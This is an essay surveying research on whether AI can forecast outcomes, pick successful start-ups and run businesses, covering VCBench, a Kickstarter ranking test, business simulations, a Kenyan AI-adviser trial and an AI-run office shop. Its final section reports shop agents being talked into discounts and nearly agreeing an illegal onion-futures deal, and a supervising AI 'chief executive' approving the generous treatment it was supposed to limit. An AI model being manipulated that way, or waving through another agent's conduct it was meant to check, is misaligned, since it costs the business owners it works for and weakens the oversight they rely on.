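A decision-maker needs to know what would happen under each option, but only the chosen option produces a result that can be used to score a forecast. An accurate forecast can also mislead. Suppose the economy is bad half the time and stays as it is whoever wins the election, and the opposition wins 80% of elections in bad times and 20% in good times. A correct forecaster will say that the economy has an 80% chance of being bad after an opposition victory and a 20% chance after a defeat, although the victory changes nothing. The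 forecaster has to compare elections that began in the same economic conditions to see that the result has no effect.

About a year before Alexander's essay, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems were significantly worse at such "if" questions than at ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was improving but still behind the best superforecasters. The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilisation, to test whether AI can predict the effects of a decision. Unlike with a real election, researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on as many times as they like.

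## Choosing which companies will succeed

A venture capitalist buys shares in a young company and profits only if they become much more valuable. Every investment is therefore a forecast, but investors get much less practice than people who enter forecasting contests.

Few start-ups succeed. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025), a test of how well AI can pick founders, counts a start-up as successful if a buyer or the stock market valued it at more than $500 million, or if it raised more than that from investors. By this standard, about 1.9% of American start-ups with early funding succeed. Roughly 45,000 of them raised at least $100,000 between 2010 and 2018, which would mean about 850 successes. By comparison, Waymo's study of how driving models improve with data had 541 million examples of driving.

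A few investments make most of the money in venture capital. *Human Capital in Venture Capital* (Jackson and Strebulaev, 2026) cites a study of one fund in which about 8% of the investments produced about 55% of the returns. If a fund puts $1 million into a company that fails, it loses $1 million. If it turns down the chance to put $1 million into a company whose shares then rise a hundredfold, it misses a profit of $99 million. Missing a great company is therefore worse than backing a bad one, an imbalance that Andreessen and Altman discuss in a podcast interview, *Marc Andreessen & Jack Altman* (2025).

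Results also typically take 8 to 12 years, and even then they are weak evidence of the investor's skill. Chen and colleagues put the success rate of leading firms at 5.6%. If a fund makes 30 investments at that rate and the outcomes are independent, it still has an 18% chance of no successes. An average fund making the same number of investments, with a success rate of 1.9%, has a 44% chance of at least one success.

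Investors learn even less from the companies they turn down. Bessemer Venture Partners publishes a list of famous companies it could have backed, including Google, but most rejected companies disappear without anybody at the firm noticing. Nobody can find out how a rejected company would have done with the firm's money and advice.

Choosing which companies will succeed has a clearer goal than the popular argument about automation suggests, because an investor's profit is an exact number. But nobody has a written procedure for choosing them, there are few examples of success, and it takes about a decade to find out whether a choice was right.

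### Andreessen's case for human investors

Marc Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invested in Facebook and Airbnb. In 2025 he said on the firm's podcast that once AI does everything else, venture capital may be "one of the last remaining fields that people are still doing", as Fortune reported.

He gave two main reasons. The first was that picking companies is an art. Futurism quotes him as saying that every great venture capitalist of the past 70 years "missed most of the great companies of his generation". If it were a science, he argued, somebody would eventually get eight out of ten right. The second was that "picking is the small part of the game". A new company needs introductions to many people, which its investors can provide, and its founders may need help coping with the pressure.

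One speaker on the podcast also conceded that AI may become better than people at picking companies. Fortune attributes this to Andreessen, while Axios' *VC balances AI potential with avoiding its own extinction* attributes it to his co-founder, Ben Horowitz. Horowitz replied that "who gets to pick" matters just as much, since access to the best companies depends on an investor's relationships and reputation.

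The low success rate is a poor argument for human investors, because it shows that picking companies is difficult, not that people have a talent for it that machines lack. If the best investors miss most of the great companies, a machine has a lower standard to beat. A company's fate may also be largely unpredictable, in which case no person or machine will ever get eight out of ten right, and the cheaper method has the advantage. Investors would be hard to replace only if some of them reliably did better than others for reasons a machine could not learn from records. Axios compares Andreessen to a frog boasting about its swimming as the water heats up, but fairly adds that self-interest doesn't make him wrong.

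### The human record

Jackson and Strebulaev provide the best evidence on whether some investors are reliably better than others. They traced more than 100,000 people who worked at American venture capital firms between 1996 and 2025. They used a language model to collect details from the firms' archived web pages, and assistants copied many of the same details by hand as a check. About 37,000 of these people were investment professionals, and 16,425 took part in at least one investment that the researchers could identify.

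Their definition of success is looser than VCBench's. A company counts as a success if it went public, reached a valuation of $1 billion, or sold for at least five times the money it had raised. Even so, only 38% of the 16,425 investors ever had a success. About 15% had three or more, and 6% had six or more.

The researchers then estimated profits for the 12,151 investors with enough data. Suppose an investor pays $1 million for 10% of a company. The company later sells a fifth of itself to new investors, which reduces the first investor's share to 8%. If a buyer then pays $500 million for the whole company, that share is worth $40 million, a profit of $39 million. For companies that were still private, the researchers cut the latest valuation by 32% because such valuations tend to be too high.

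Total profits came to about $1.2 trillion in 2024 dollars. The top 5% of investors, about 600 people, made 90% of this, and the top 1% made 57%. Only 20% to 40% of the investors made any profit over their careers, depending on how much the money could have earned elsewhere.

This concentration could arise by luck alone, since a few of 12,000 lottery players would also win nearly all the money. The better evidence of skill is that success tends to repeat. Compared with investors who had no earlier successes, those with one were 1.8 percentage points more likely to succeed with their next investment, and those with five or more were 6.7 points more likely. That is a large difference when the average success rate was about 14%, although even the most successful group probably succeeded no more than about one time in five.

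Venture capitalists' repeated success could come from picking better companies, giving them better help, or having better access to them. Jackson and Strebulaev could not separate the first two explanations, but they studied access using the Midas List, *Forbes* magazine's annual ranking of the world's top 100 venture capitalists. They reconstructed the ranking as well as they could, and compared people who only just made the list with people who only just missed it. The two groups should have been about equally skilled, but those on the list did better over the next few years, with a success rate about 10% above the average.

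Being on a list doesn't improve an investor's judgement. The companies that these investors already owned did no better than before, which suggests that the publicity mainly helped them get into good new deals. One lucky success can therefore give an investor a lasting advantage, because it makes them better known and better founders then approach them. Investors may still be skilled at picking companies, but a long record of success overstates that skill.

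Pension funds and others who supply most of the money may not benefit from venture capitalists' skill. Venture capitalists with certain backgrounds, such as having run a successful start-up, had more successes, but funds whose teams included such people did not give their outside investors measurably higher returns after fees. Jackson and Strebulaev suggest that the best venture capitalists may keep the gains by charging more, or that the data on fund returns may be too poor to reveal a difference. Venture capital firms traditionally charge 2% of the fund each year and 20% of the profits, so software that picked companies equally well could be a better deal for a pension fund if its fees were much lower.

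### Picking founders from their careers

VCBench tests only the ability to pick which companies will succeed. Chen and colleagues, several of whom work for a venture capital firm, collected profiles of 9,000 founders, most of whom started American companies between 2010 and 2018. Of these founders, 810 (9%) succeeded. Each profile gives only the new company's industry and the founder's history before starting it, such as degrees, jobs and earlier companies sold. It contains nothing about the product, the customers or the share price.

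A language model may have read about a famous founder, and could then recognise the person instead of making a prediction. In an early trial, OpenAI's o3 model used web searches to identify a founder in under two minutes from a work history without the founder's name. The researchers therefore disguised the profiles:

1. They removed the names of people, companies and universities, along with places and dates.
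2. They replaced each university with its position in a world ranking, and the dates of each job with its approximate length.
3. They merged similar industries into 61 groups, so that a rare one would not give a founder away.
4. They removed founders whom the models had identified at least twice.

To test whether the disguised profiles hid the founders' identities, the researchers asked two models to name 300 of the successful founders. A Gemini model with web search identified 77% from the original profiles and 15% from the disguised ones. A DeepSeek model without web search identified 17% from the original profiles and 1.3% from the disguised ones.

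The models also scored much worse at predicting success when the profiles were disguised. GPT-4o's precision, the share of its picks that succeeded, fell from 45.8% with the original profiles to 29.1% with the disguised ones. Recall, the share of all successes that a model picked, fell from 20.6% to 7.0% for o3. The disguised profiles also contain less useful information, but Chen and colleagues suspect that most of the drop occurred because the models could no longer recognise the companies. Any test that uses details of real companies from the past is therefore likely to exaggerate a model's skill.

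Hiding identities doesn't remove hindsight completely. All nine models tested had learned from text written after most of these companies had succeeded or failed. Even without recognising a particular founder, a model may know that certain kinds of software company did well in the 2010s, whereas an investor in 2012 had to guess which kinds would.

### Correcting for the base rate

A precision of 29.1% is about five times the leading firms' 5.6%, but the two figures come from different populations. The base rate, meaning the share of all founders who succeed, is 9% in VCBench and 1.9% in reality. Chen and colleagues included a high share of successes to make the results more stable. This also makes high precision easier to achieve, because even random picks would be right 9% of the time.

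GPT-4o picked 16.2% of the successful founders, or 131 people. With a precision of 29.1%, it must also have picked about 320 of the 8,190 who failed, or 3.9%. Now consider 1,000 real founders, of whom 19 will succeed and 981 will fail. If the model's error rates carry over, it will pick

0.162 × 19 ≈ 3.1 successes and 0.039 × 981 ≈ 38.3 failures

so its precision will be

3.1 / (3.1 + 38.3) ≈ 7.4%

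The same calculation for six of the nine models gives:

| Model | Precision in VCBench | Recall | Picks per 1,000 real founders | Precision at the real base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.1% | 3.0% | 3 | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 53.7% | 4.3% | 4 | 19% |
| o3 | 42.4% | 7.0% | 11 | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 29.1% | 16.2% | 41 | 7.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.2% | 59.0% | 287 | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 69.1% | 478 | 2.7% |

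GPT-4o still beats the leading firms after the correction, by 7.4% to 5.6%. Chen and colleagues instead converted the firms' success rate to VCBench's scale by multiplying it in proportion to the base rate, which gave about 26.5%. They acknowledge that precision does not really scale this way. The method used above would give the firms about 23%, so the proportional adjustment slightly understated the model's lead.

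The most precise model, DeepSeek-V3, picked only 42 of the 9,000 founders. Of those, 24 were successful, but the model missed 97% of the successes. That might not matter to a single fund, which needs only a few dozen companies. If these error rates held for 10,000 real founders, the model would pick about 26, and nearly six of those would build companies that met VCBench's standard of success, which would be an extraordinary record for a fund.

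There are good reasons to doubt that a fund could achieve it. Chen and colleagues traced the unusually high precision in one part of their data to founders with extreme histories, such as having already sold or listed a company for more than $500 million. Every investor wants to back such people, so a fund would have to persuade these founders to take its money and would probably pay a high price for the shares. VCBench ignores price, although a good company can be a bad investment at a high enough price.

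The researchers also ranked the models with a formula that gives precision more weight than recall, because they think backing a failure costs an investor more than missing a success. Andreessen thinks missing a success costs more, and the way venture capital makes its profits supports him. VCBench treats a company worth $500 million and one worth $500 billion as equal successes. A model that found many $500 million companies but missed every $500 billion one would score well and could still produce poor returns.

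### How much the language model adds

A much simpler method does almost as well. *Predicting Founder Success Without an LLM* (2026) describes a test of a random forest on the public half of VCBench. A random forest combines many decision trees, each a series of simple questions, such as whether the founder has sold a company before and how highly the founder's university ranks. An algorithm chooses the questions that best separate successes from failures in the training data.

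The random forest had a precision of 25.1% and a recall of 23.5%. It scored 24.6% on VCBench's combined measure, against 25.1% for GPT-4o, and the calculation took less than two minutes on a laptop. The paper describes the forest's precision as roughly 13 times the real-world precision of an average fund, but that compares a result at a 9% base rate with one at 1.9%. Adjusted to the 1.9% base rate, the forest's precision is about 6%, or a little over three times the average.

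The comparison isn't quite equal, because the random forest learned from thousands of labelled founders in the same dataset, while the language models were not trained on it. Still, it suggests that a founder's career provides a modest amount of useful information, and that a few dozen measurements can capture most of it. Much more accurate predictions will probably require information about the company as well as a better model.

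*Analyze Like a Venture Capitalist* (Pei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds some of that information by giving a language model evidence about the company, its investors' records and the network of earlier deals. The system improved the precision of the top five picks by 22.1% over the best previous methods. But part of this information comes from people's choices, so a model can learn to follow respected investors, much as forecasting models can copy a market price. This would be less useful to a fund that wanted to invest first, or if people no longer chose which companies to back.

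Pei and colleagues also point out that some companies recorded as failures may still succeed, and their system gives less weight to failures that look mislabelled. VCBench has the same problem, since it generally counts a company as a failure if it has not succeeded within eight years, while successful companies often take up to twelve. A model that correctly predicted one of these later successes would be marked wrong.

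The success rate of leading firms also reflects more than their skill at picking. Their investors met the founders and saw the products, so they had far more information than the models. But they could back only companies that accepted their money, and they then helped those companies, which may have raised their success rate. The models also had the advantage of choosing among companies that had all raised money, which meant that investors had already turned away many of the weakest. VCBench shows that a machine can find useful patterns in founders' careers, but given these differences, the gap between 7.4% and 5.6% is too small to settle whether it picks better than a leading firm.

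### A test on live Kickstarter campaigns

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, avoided the problem of hindsight with a prospective test. They used Kickstarter, a website where people pay in advance for products that are usually still in development. The test worked as follows:

1. The researchers chose 30 American technology projects that were still raising money and had launched after the models' training data ended.
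2. GPT-5 wrote a summary of about 500 words for each project, without its name, its funding target or the amount raised so far.
3. Each of 19 language models compared every project with every other and said which would raise more. It did this twice for each pair, with the order reversed the second time, which made 870 comparisons. The number of wins determined each project's place in the model's ranking.
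4. The researchers recruited 346 managers online, who made three comparisons each. Together these produced one ranking.
5. Three investors ranked all 30 projects on paper while on camera, so that they could not use AI.
6. The researchers published the predictions in advance, and later compared the rankings with the money that each project raised.

They measured each ranking with a rank correlation,

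ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of projects and d is the difference between a project's predicted and actual positions. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random rankings average 0.

| | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best of the three investors | 0.45 | 67% |
| 346 managers combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Weakest of the three investors | 0.04 | 52% |

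The gap between Gemini and the managers is very unlikely to be luck (p = 0.001). The gap between Gemini and the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063, above the usual threshold of 0.05). Gemini was also the best of 19 models, and the top scorer in a large group has usually had some luck. But most of the GPT-5 models scored between 0.67 and 0.71, so the result doesn't depend on one model. Combining Gemini's ranking with the best investor's reduced the correlation to 0.67.

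The investors were students or recent graduates of a highly ranked business school who had worked in fields such as banking, consulting and venture capital. The study therefore gives good evidence that the best models beat ordinary managers at this task, and weaker evidence that they beat trained investors. It gives no evidence on whether they would beat leading venture capitalists, the few hundred people who make most of the profits.

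Csaszar and colleagues repeated the test with 26 other projects. The models' correlations were somewhat lower, partly because more of the projects raised almost nothing and were hard to tell apart. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were again among the best. No people took part in the second test, so it adds no evidence on the gap between people and machines.

The study's list of projects suggests that part of the task was easy. Of the 30 projects, 13 were physical products and 17 were apps, websites or other software. No software project raised more than $15,600, while eight of the physical products raised more than $20,000. A rule that always picks the physical product over the software, and picks at random when both projects are of the same type, would put about 69% of the pairs in the right order, slightly more than the best investor did. The rule has an unfair advantage because it was chosen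 with the results in view, but anyone familiar with Kickstarter might have guessed it. The best model's 79% is clearly better, though its lead over this simple rule is smaller than its lead over the managers.

Many of the comparisons would also not interest an investor. Nineteen of the projects missed their funding targets, so about 39% of the pairs consisted of two failed projects. A forecaster got as much credit for knowing that one failed app would raise $35 and another $10 as for finding the best project.

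Csaszar and colleagues also measured how much money each forecaster's top five projects raised, as a share of what the actual top five raised. The best investor scored 50%. The managers scored 85%, about as well as the best models, despite their poor overall ranking. But two projects, a ring for controlling a computer and a modular vacuum cleaner, raised $911,000 of the $1.3 million total. Anyone who had both in the top five scored at least 78%, so the score depends almost entirely on picking those two. Venture capital results are unreliable too, because they also depend heavily on a few companies.

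### From weeks of fundraising to years of business

Money raised on Kickstarter is a fair measure of whether people want a product, but a company can raise a lot and still fail. A forecaster who correctly ranked the Coolest Cooler above Oculus by money raised would have chosen the wrong company to own. The Coolest Cooler, a picnic box with a built-in blender, raised $13 million in 2014, but its maker closed five years later without delivering to thousands of backers. Oculus raised $2.4 million for its virtual-reality headset in 2012, and Facebook bought the company two years later for about $2 billion.

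Kickstarter results may even mislead a venture capitalist. Physical products did far better than software in the test, probably because backers like to receive an object for their money. But about 44% of the companies in Jackson and Strebulaev's data are software companies, and an investor who avoided them would have missed many of the largest successes of recent decades. A model could presumably learn that the two markets differ, but the Kickstarter test doesn't show that it has.

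A campaign also ends before most of the difficulties of running a business begin. The company still has to manufacture the product, survive its competitors and perhaps change its plans completely. Csaszar and colleagues call Kickstarter fundraising an incomplete measure of a venture's performance. They accept that it may not require the kind of judgement about businesses without precedent that critics such as Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg have in mind, and they suggest testing AI over longer periods and on outcomes that depend on what the company and its competitors do.

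Kickstarter campaigns finish within weeks, which limits the test's relevance but makes it useful for training. Their results are public, so a developer could collect thousands of examples and reward a model for accurate predictions. Later events, such as whether a start-up raises more money within two years, could provide further scores long before anyone knows the company's final value. Each of these measures can mislead, because a company that raises money easily may still earn little. But investors also have to rely on such early signs, since they cannot wait a decade before making their next investment.

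### Winning the deal and helping the company

The second half of Andreessen's argument, that picking is only a small part of the job, has better support than the first. The Midas List results suggest that reputation helps investors get into good deals, and there is also evidence that investors help their companies. In a 2016 study, Shai Bernstein, Xavier Giroud and Richard Townsend found that when new airline routes made it quicker for investors to visit their companies, those companies became more innovative and more likely to succeed. The investors had picked the companies before the new flights began, so better picking can't explain the improvement.

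This supports the claim that people are useful in venture capital, but not that they are needed to choose the companies. A firm could let software choose and employ people to win over founders and advise them. Axios reports that firms already automate some office work, use AI to research possible investments and need fewer junior staff. Founders also want a quick decision and a good price, which don't depend on personal relationships, and a firm that relied on software might be able to offer both.

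Some investment firms use software to help choose companies. EQT Ventures, a European firm, built a system called Motherbrain to search data on many companies for promising ones. The firm used it to find Peakon, a maker of software for employee surveys, which Workday bought for $700 million in 2021. But people at the firm still decided whether to invest. QuantumLight, which Revolut's founder Nik Storonsky set up, relies on its model to choose companies. It raised a $250 million fund in 2025, so its final results are unlikely to be known before the mid-2030s.

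One good sale is weak evidence of skill, whether an algorithm or a person chose the company. Suppose a fund's software succeeds 7.4% of the time, as GPT-4o would after the base-rate correction, while leading firms succeed 5.6% of the time. Out of 30 investments, the software would find 2.2 successes on average and a leading firm 1.7. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, the fund would need to make about 1,300 investments, more than most firms make in decades.

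A fund's advantage might also disappear before anyone could measure it. If many funds used similar models, they would compete to invest in the same start-ups and drive up the price of shares. Founders would learn which details raise a model's rating and put them in their applications. Csaszar and colleagues expect that once good predictions are widely available, investors will gain an advantage from private information and from acting faster than rivals. The market for start-ups changes when investors get better at predicting it, unlike the handwritten numbers on cheques, which stay the same when a bank buys better software to read them.

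## Setting a company's strategy and running it

An investor chooses among other people's plans, while the head of a company also has to decide which plans to consider and then carry one out. Profit is a measurable part of the goal, but somebody still has to decide how much of this year's profit to give up for later growth. A company also cannot repeat a year to find out what another plan would have earned.

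The hope that a machine could run a company is older than the term "artificial intelligence". Csaszar and colleagues recount that in 1943 Alan Turing told fellow mathematician Claude Shannon that he wanted to build a mediocre brain, like that of the president of the American Telephone and Telegraph Company, rather than a powerful one. It would take in facts about prices and determine whether to buy or sell.

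### The argument from heavier-than-air flight

*Theory Is All You Need* (Felin and Holweg, 2024) makes the most developed case for leaving such decisions to people. Felin and Holweg expect a language model's answers to follow whatever its training texts most often state. They imagine a model trained in 1633 on everything written up to then. Nearly all its books on astronomy would put the earth at the centre of the universe, so the model would call Galileo deluded. It would be more likely to accept astrology, which the eminent astronomer Tycho Brahe had defended in print, than Galileo's claim that the earth moves.

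Their wider target is the principle that the strength of a belief should match the evidence for it. This is usually sensible, but people who start something new have to believe in it before the evidence does much to support them. The belief then leads them to collect evidence that nobody else has looked for. Felin and Holweg's main example is the invention of the aeroplane:

1. The evidence was against it. People had been trying and failing to fly for centuries. The scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out in 1888 that no flying bird weighed more than 50 pounds, and concluded that a machine carrying a person could not fly. The glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal died in a crash in 1896. Samuel Langley's aircraft failed in front of a crowd in 1903, nine weeks before the Wright brothers succeeded.
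2. The Wrights believed in it anyway. Wilbur Wright wrote in a letter that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible".
3. The belief changed which facts they studied. LeConte had looked at how much birds weigh, while the Wrights watched how birds position their wings in a turn. Other people counted the crashes as evidence against flight, while the brothers asked for the records and worked out why each attempt had failed.
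4. They formed a theory of what flight requires, which split the task into three problems: lift, propulsion and steering.
5. They ran experiments. In a wind tunnel that they built themselves, they varied the shape and angle of small wings and measured the lift of each. Their figures differed from Lilienthal's, and they designed their aircraft from the new ones.
6. They asked the US Weather Bureau where they could find steady wind, open space, soft ground and privacy. They chose Kitty Hawk in North Carolina, and flew there in December 1903.

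The formula for lift helps to explain why LeConte's figures misled him:

L = ½ρv²SC

Here ρ is the density of the air, v is the speed, S is the area of the wing, and C depends on the wing's shape and angle. At twice the speed, the same wing can lift four times the weight. A heavy bird cannot fly fast enough because its muscles are too weak, but a good engine produces far more power for its weight. LeConte had found a real pattern, but it came from the limits of muscle, and he could not have learned what an engine could do by weighing more birds.

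Felin and Holweg think the most valuable business decisions work the same way. If an opportunity is visible in existing data, competitors can see it too, and firms that all consult the same model will get similar answers. A firm gains an advantage from a theory that others don't share and from the experiments it leads to. They expect AI to take over many routine decisions, and to help people challenge their own thinking in some of the others.

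### Whether a machine could do the same

Felin and Holweg admit that they chose the Wright brothers as their example knowing how the story ended, and that it is hard to tell beforehand whether a belief is deluded or merely ahead of its time. Lilienthal and Langley were also convinced that people could fly and had their own theories about how to do it, so conviction and a theory cannot explain why the Wrights succeeded and Langley didn't. The Wrights' way of testing probably explains more. Their wind tunnel let them measure a wing's performance quickly and cheaply, without risking a pilot, and a machine can learn from that kind of feedback.

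Most business theories also fail, since almost every founder presumably has one and few start-ups succeed. A fair test would compare a model's proposals with those of all founders, including those whose start-ups failed.

An early reply, the blog post *A Review of “Theory Is All You Need” by Felin and Holwig* (2024), argues that a model, like the Wrights, can both hold an unorthodox belief and experiment. It says a model can hold such a belief if a user asks it to, and gives the example of Claude 3 Sonnet, which denied that a table is conscious but defended the possibility when told to act as a creative scientist. The post also argues that an experiment is a sequence of actions, and that a model can learn to predict a suitable next action much as it learns to predict the next word. The first point is weak, because producing an odd belief is much easier than picking a fruitful one. The second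 has held up better, since AI agents now write and run experiments, though not always well, as Epoch AI found.

Language models have refuted conjectures that had stood for decades, so Felin and Holweg's further claim that such models could not produce new knowledge except by a fluke is no longer tenable. They did allow in a footnote that later systems might manage it. But McBride (2026) argues in *Mean Articulation Machines* that although people describe breakthroughs in text, nobody can simply mine that text for the next one. Training on the text alone may indeed not be enough, and businesses mostly lack the quick checks that helped in mathematics. A mathematician can check a counterexample in minutes, whereas a company that wants to test a new kind of shop has to open one.

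### Risk and uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. Risk has probabilities that people can calculate or measure. A champagne maker doesn't know which bottles will burst, but knows from experience roughly how many will, and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. Uncertainty arises when a situation is too unlike any other for anyone to work out the probabilities. Knight thought that true profit comes from uncertainty, because if everyone could calculate the odds of a venture, competition would remove the profit.

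Suppose that a new product will earn $10 million if it succeeds and lose $2 million if it fails. With a probability of success p, the average result in millions of dollars is

10p − 2(1 − p) = 12p − 2

If similar launches succeed 30% of the time, the firm can expect to gain $1.6 million and should probably go ahead. If the firm knows only that p is between 10% and 50%, the expected result could be anything from a loss of $0.8 million to a gain of $4 million, and the formula can't show whether to launch. In real cases, people may not even be able to list the possible outcomes. The Wrights, for example, could hardly have put a value on the airline industry.

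Forecasting contests suggest that Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty is less sharp than it looks, since people and machines give useful probabilities for many events that happen only once. But the questions in those contests come with a fixed list of answers. When there is no such list, a human manager doesn't have the probabilities either, so uncertainty alone is no reason to prefer a person. In such cases it makes sense to start small, because a cheap trial that narrows the range for p can be worth more than further analysis, whether a person or a machine proposes it.

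### What AI can do and what firms let it do

In 2026 the journal *Strategy Science* devoted an issue to the question of whether AI can do strategy. Its introduction, *Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), treats a machine's ability and a firm's willingness to rely on it as separate matters. For ability, it ranks strategic questions by how far the answer lies from existing data:

| Question | Example |
|---|---|
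| What will happen if things continue as they are? | Planning a factory's capacity from a sales forecast |
| What will happen if we do this familiar thing? | Finding out whether coupons win new sales or go to people who would have bought anyway |
| What would happen if we copied something that worked elsewhere? | Apple designing its own laptop chips after doing so for phones |
| What would make an entirely new kind of business possible? | Sam Walton arranging Walmart's shops to solve a supply problem |

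AI already does much of the analysis for the first two. For the last, the essay leaves people to frame the problem, partly because the data needed to judge a new business don't exist until somebody pays to launch it.

A firm can delegate progressively more to AI, from gathering information to suggesting options, making repeated decisions within set limits, and committing the whole company to a merger. The essay gives four conditions for delegating more: someone must be able to score the AI's decisions credibly and often, the firm must be able to limit or undo the damage, the stated goal must be hard to game, and someone must answer for the result. Financial firms handed trading decisions to software once it had a record of doing better, without requiring it to reason like a trader. The essay therefore predicts that firms will first use AI for strategy where its performance is easiest to measure.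 By this reasoning, a board might not let a model plan mergers even if it were quite good at it, because the board would need years to find out.

The contributors disagree about how much of strategy AI will be able to do. Felin argues that AI cannot do strategy because it recombines past patterns. Felipe Csaszar, who led the Kickstarter test, thinks AI's success depends on whether people can make strategy checkable enough for AI to learn from. The sociologist James Evans would use AI to provoke disagreement inside a firm instead of asking it for one recommendation.

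The issue's experiments also had mixed results. In one, machine learning predicted the stock market's reaction to acquisitions better than human decision-makers did. In another, language models looking for useful comparisons between business problems rarely missed a valid one but often added false ones, while people made the opposite mistakes. In a third, using a language model led people to consider more aspects of a problem in less depth and did not improve their foresight.

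### Running a battery company in a simulation

The first experiments with language models covered only writing and judging plans. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) used material from a start-up competition and an accelerator, a programme that trains and funds young companies, and found the models comparable to entrepreneurs and investors. GPT-3.5's ratings of start-ups' strategies had a correlation of 0.52 with those of experts. The study didn't test whether the experts were right, so the correlation doesn't show that the model's ratings were accurate.

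*How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) tested 34 AI models on Back Bay Battery, a business-school simulation in which the player runs a battery maker for eight years and has to deal with the results of earlier decisions. At first, an established type of battery brings in 80% of the revenue and a new type brings in the rest. Each year, the player reads about sales, customers and market news, then enters 14 numbers for sales forecasts, prices and the division of a small research budget.

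Around the fourth year, foreign competition cuts into sales of the old battery. The new one needs several years of research before many customers want it, so a player who waits for the decline before investing is too late. But a player who invests too much too early loses the profits that pay for the research. The game dismisses players who make losses three years in a row or whose sales fall too far short of their forecasts.

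A model might have read a guide to winning Back Bay Battery, a popular exercise, so the researchers changed every name that could identify it and rewrote the introduction. Four of six models gave detailed and accurate advice on how to win when asked about the exercise by its real name, but none could when asked about it by its disguised name.

The score was the average of total profit, total revenue, and the new battery's revenue in the final year, each rescaled so that the worst run got 0 and the best got 1. For comparison, the researchers had the first attempts of 249 MBA students.

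Early models such as GPT-3.5 did much worse than the students. By early 2025 several models beat the average student, led by OpenAI's o3-mini, with o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash behind it. But GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and later Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, scored below the student average, although they were better than their predecessors at science and mathematics. These newer models made good profits from the old battery but neglected the new one. GPT-5's stated reasons for stopping all research on the new battery were the long wait for results and the poor fit with current demand.

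This looks like the backward-looking judgement that Felin and Holweg describe, but GPT-5 may instead have assumed that the goal was profit. The simulation fixed the options, the number of years and the payoff of each decision, but no one told the players whether to pursue profit, revenue or growth. A run with the highest profit of all and the lowest result on the other two measures would score only 0.33. Allen and McDonald tested this explanation by telling the models to focus on the new technology. GPT-5 improved only slightly, so misreading the goal was probably not its main problem. The same instruction made o3-mini much worse, because it overspent on the new battery and was dismissed earlier.

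The students are an imperfect benchmark. They played at home, and their course on innovation had probably taught them to expect a new technology to overtake an old one. The newest models in the study date from late 2025, so the study doesn't show whether the decline has continued. As Csaszar and colleagues object, a simulation tests decisions against payoffs that its designers already know, so it involves uncertainty in Knight's sense only from the player's point of view.

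heise online's *AI as boss* reports a similar experiment from Cambridge's business school with an older model, GPT-4o. The model and 344 people, a mix of students and bank managers, ran virtual car makers in a simulation of the American market, with more than 500,000 possible combinations of decisions in each round. GPT-4o did better on the main business figures but coped badly with market shocks.

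### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

Decisions in a real business are not limited to a list of 14 numbers. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, studied 640 people in Kenya who ran small firms such as food stalls, poultry farms and computer shops. They gave a randomly chosen group unlimited access to a GPT-4-based adviser through WhatsApp, and gave the others a standard business guide. The adviser answered each question with three to five suggestions and explained how to carry them out. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the trial ran from May to November 2023, and 80% of the owners had never used generative AI.

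The researchers then surveyed the owners four times over two months and combined their revenues and profits into one measure. The effects below are in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the results vary between businesses.

| Group | Effect of the AI adviser | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All owners | 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 |
| Below-average performers before the trial | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
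| Above-average performers before the trial | 0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 |

"Average" here means the median, so each group has half of the owners. The weaker half's loss is nearly 10% of revenue or profit and is unlikely to be chance. The stronger half's gain is about 15%, but it is less certain because its interval includes zero. The difference between the two halves is more certain than the gain.

In their 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues thought that the weaker owners did worse because they asked about harder problems. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, drops this explanation. Weaker and stronger owners asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they put different advice into practice. An owner given several suggestions has to know which one suits the business. A price cut, for instance, might bring more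 customers to a busy shop but ruin one that barely covers its costs.

The trial fixed the measure of success and let the owners decide everything else, including what to ask GPT-4 and what to do with its answers. It therefore tested GPT-4 as an adviser and not as a manager. A better model might give safer suggestions, or prompt the owner for more detail about the business first, but it would still depend on the owner's judgement unless it also chose among the suggestions and acted on them.

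### A shop run by Claude

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude had some starting money and instructions to make a profit. It decided what to stock, set prices, looked for suppliers and dealt with customers by chat, while people did the physical work.

The shop lost money. Claude was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but it ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and let customers talk it into discounts. A shopkeeper with a list of costs would have seen these mistakes at once, without needing any foresight.

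In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 ran the business. It expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare. The models had better tools for tracking stock, costs and customers. One of the most useful changes was a fixed procedure that made Claude check prices and delivery times before it quoted a price. A second AI agent, acting as chief executive, helped less, because it usually approved the generous treatment of customers that it was supposed to limit. The agents were also still easy to mislead, and were ready to agree a price for a large future delivery of onions until somebody told them that American law bans onion futures.

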